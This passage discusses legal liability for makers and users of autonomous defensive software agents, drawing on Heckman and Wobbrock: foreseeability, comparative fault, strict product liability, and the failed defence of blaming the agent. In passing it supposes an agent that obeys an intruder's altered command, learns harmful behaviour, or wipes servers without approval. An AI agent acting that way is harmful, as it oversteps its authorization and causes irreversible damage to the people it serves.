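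Foreseeability would probably also count against the maker of a defensive agent. In Heckman and Wobbrock's example, a designer locks a prototype in her office, and a burglar breaks in and runs it. She is probably not liable for the damage, because she could not reasonably have foreseen this. The maker of a defensive agent sells it for use on networks with intruders in them, so it could hardly claim that it did not foresee an altered command. It might have a better defence if the agent had learned its harmful behaviour from the customer's staff, since a designer cannot foresee everything an adaptive agent will learn.

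The customer's own carelessness can reduce the damages it recovers. Suppose a company loses $100,000 because it turned off command signing against the maker's instructions, and a court finds it 90 per cent at fault. It would still recover $10,000 in some states, but nothing in a state that bars claims from anyone at least half at fault.

Strict product liability requires no proof of carelessness, but it may not help much here. Heckman and Wobbrock explain that it covers products rather than services, so an agent built for one customer might fall outside it. Most states also excluded purely economic losses, which would rule out a claim for a day's lost work.

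A company cannot escape responsibility by blaming its agent, a defence that had already failed in court by 1999. Heckman and Wobbrock add that relying totally on a computer is probably not reasonable care when a mistake could do enormous harm. On that view, a company that let its agent wipe servers without approval could be negligent, even if an intruder gave the command. They also expected the law to hold designers responsible for an agent's misconduct to the extent that users could not understand what the agent could do and how it would decide.
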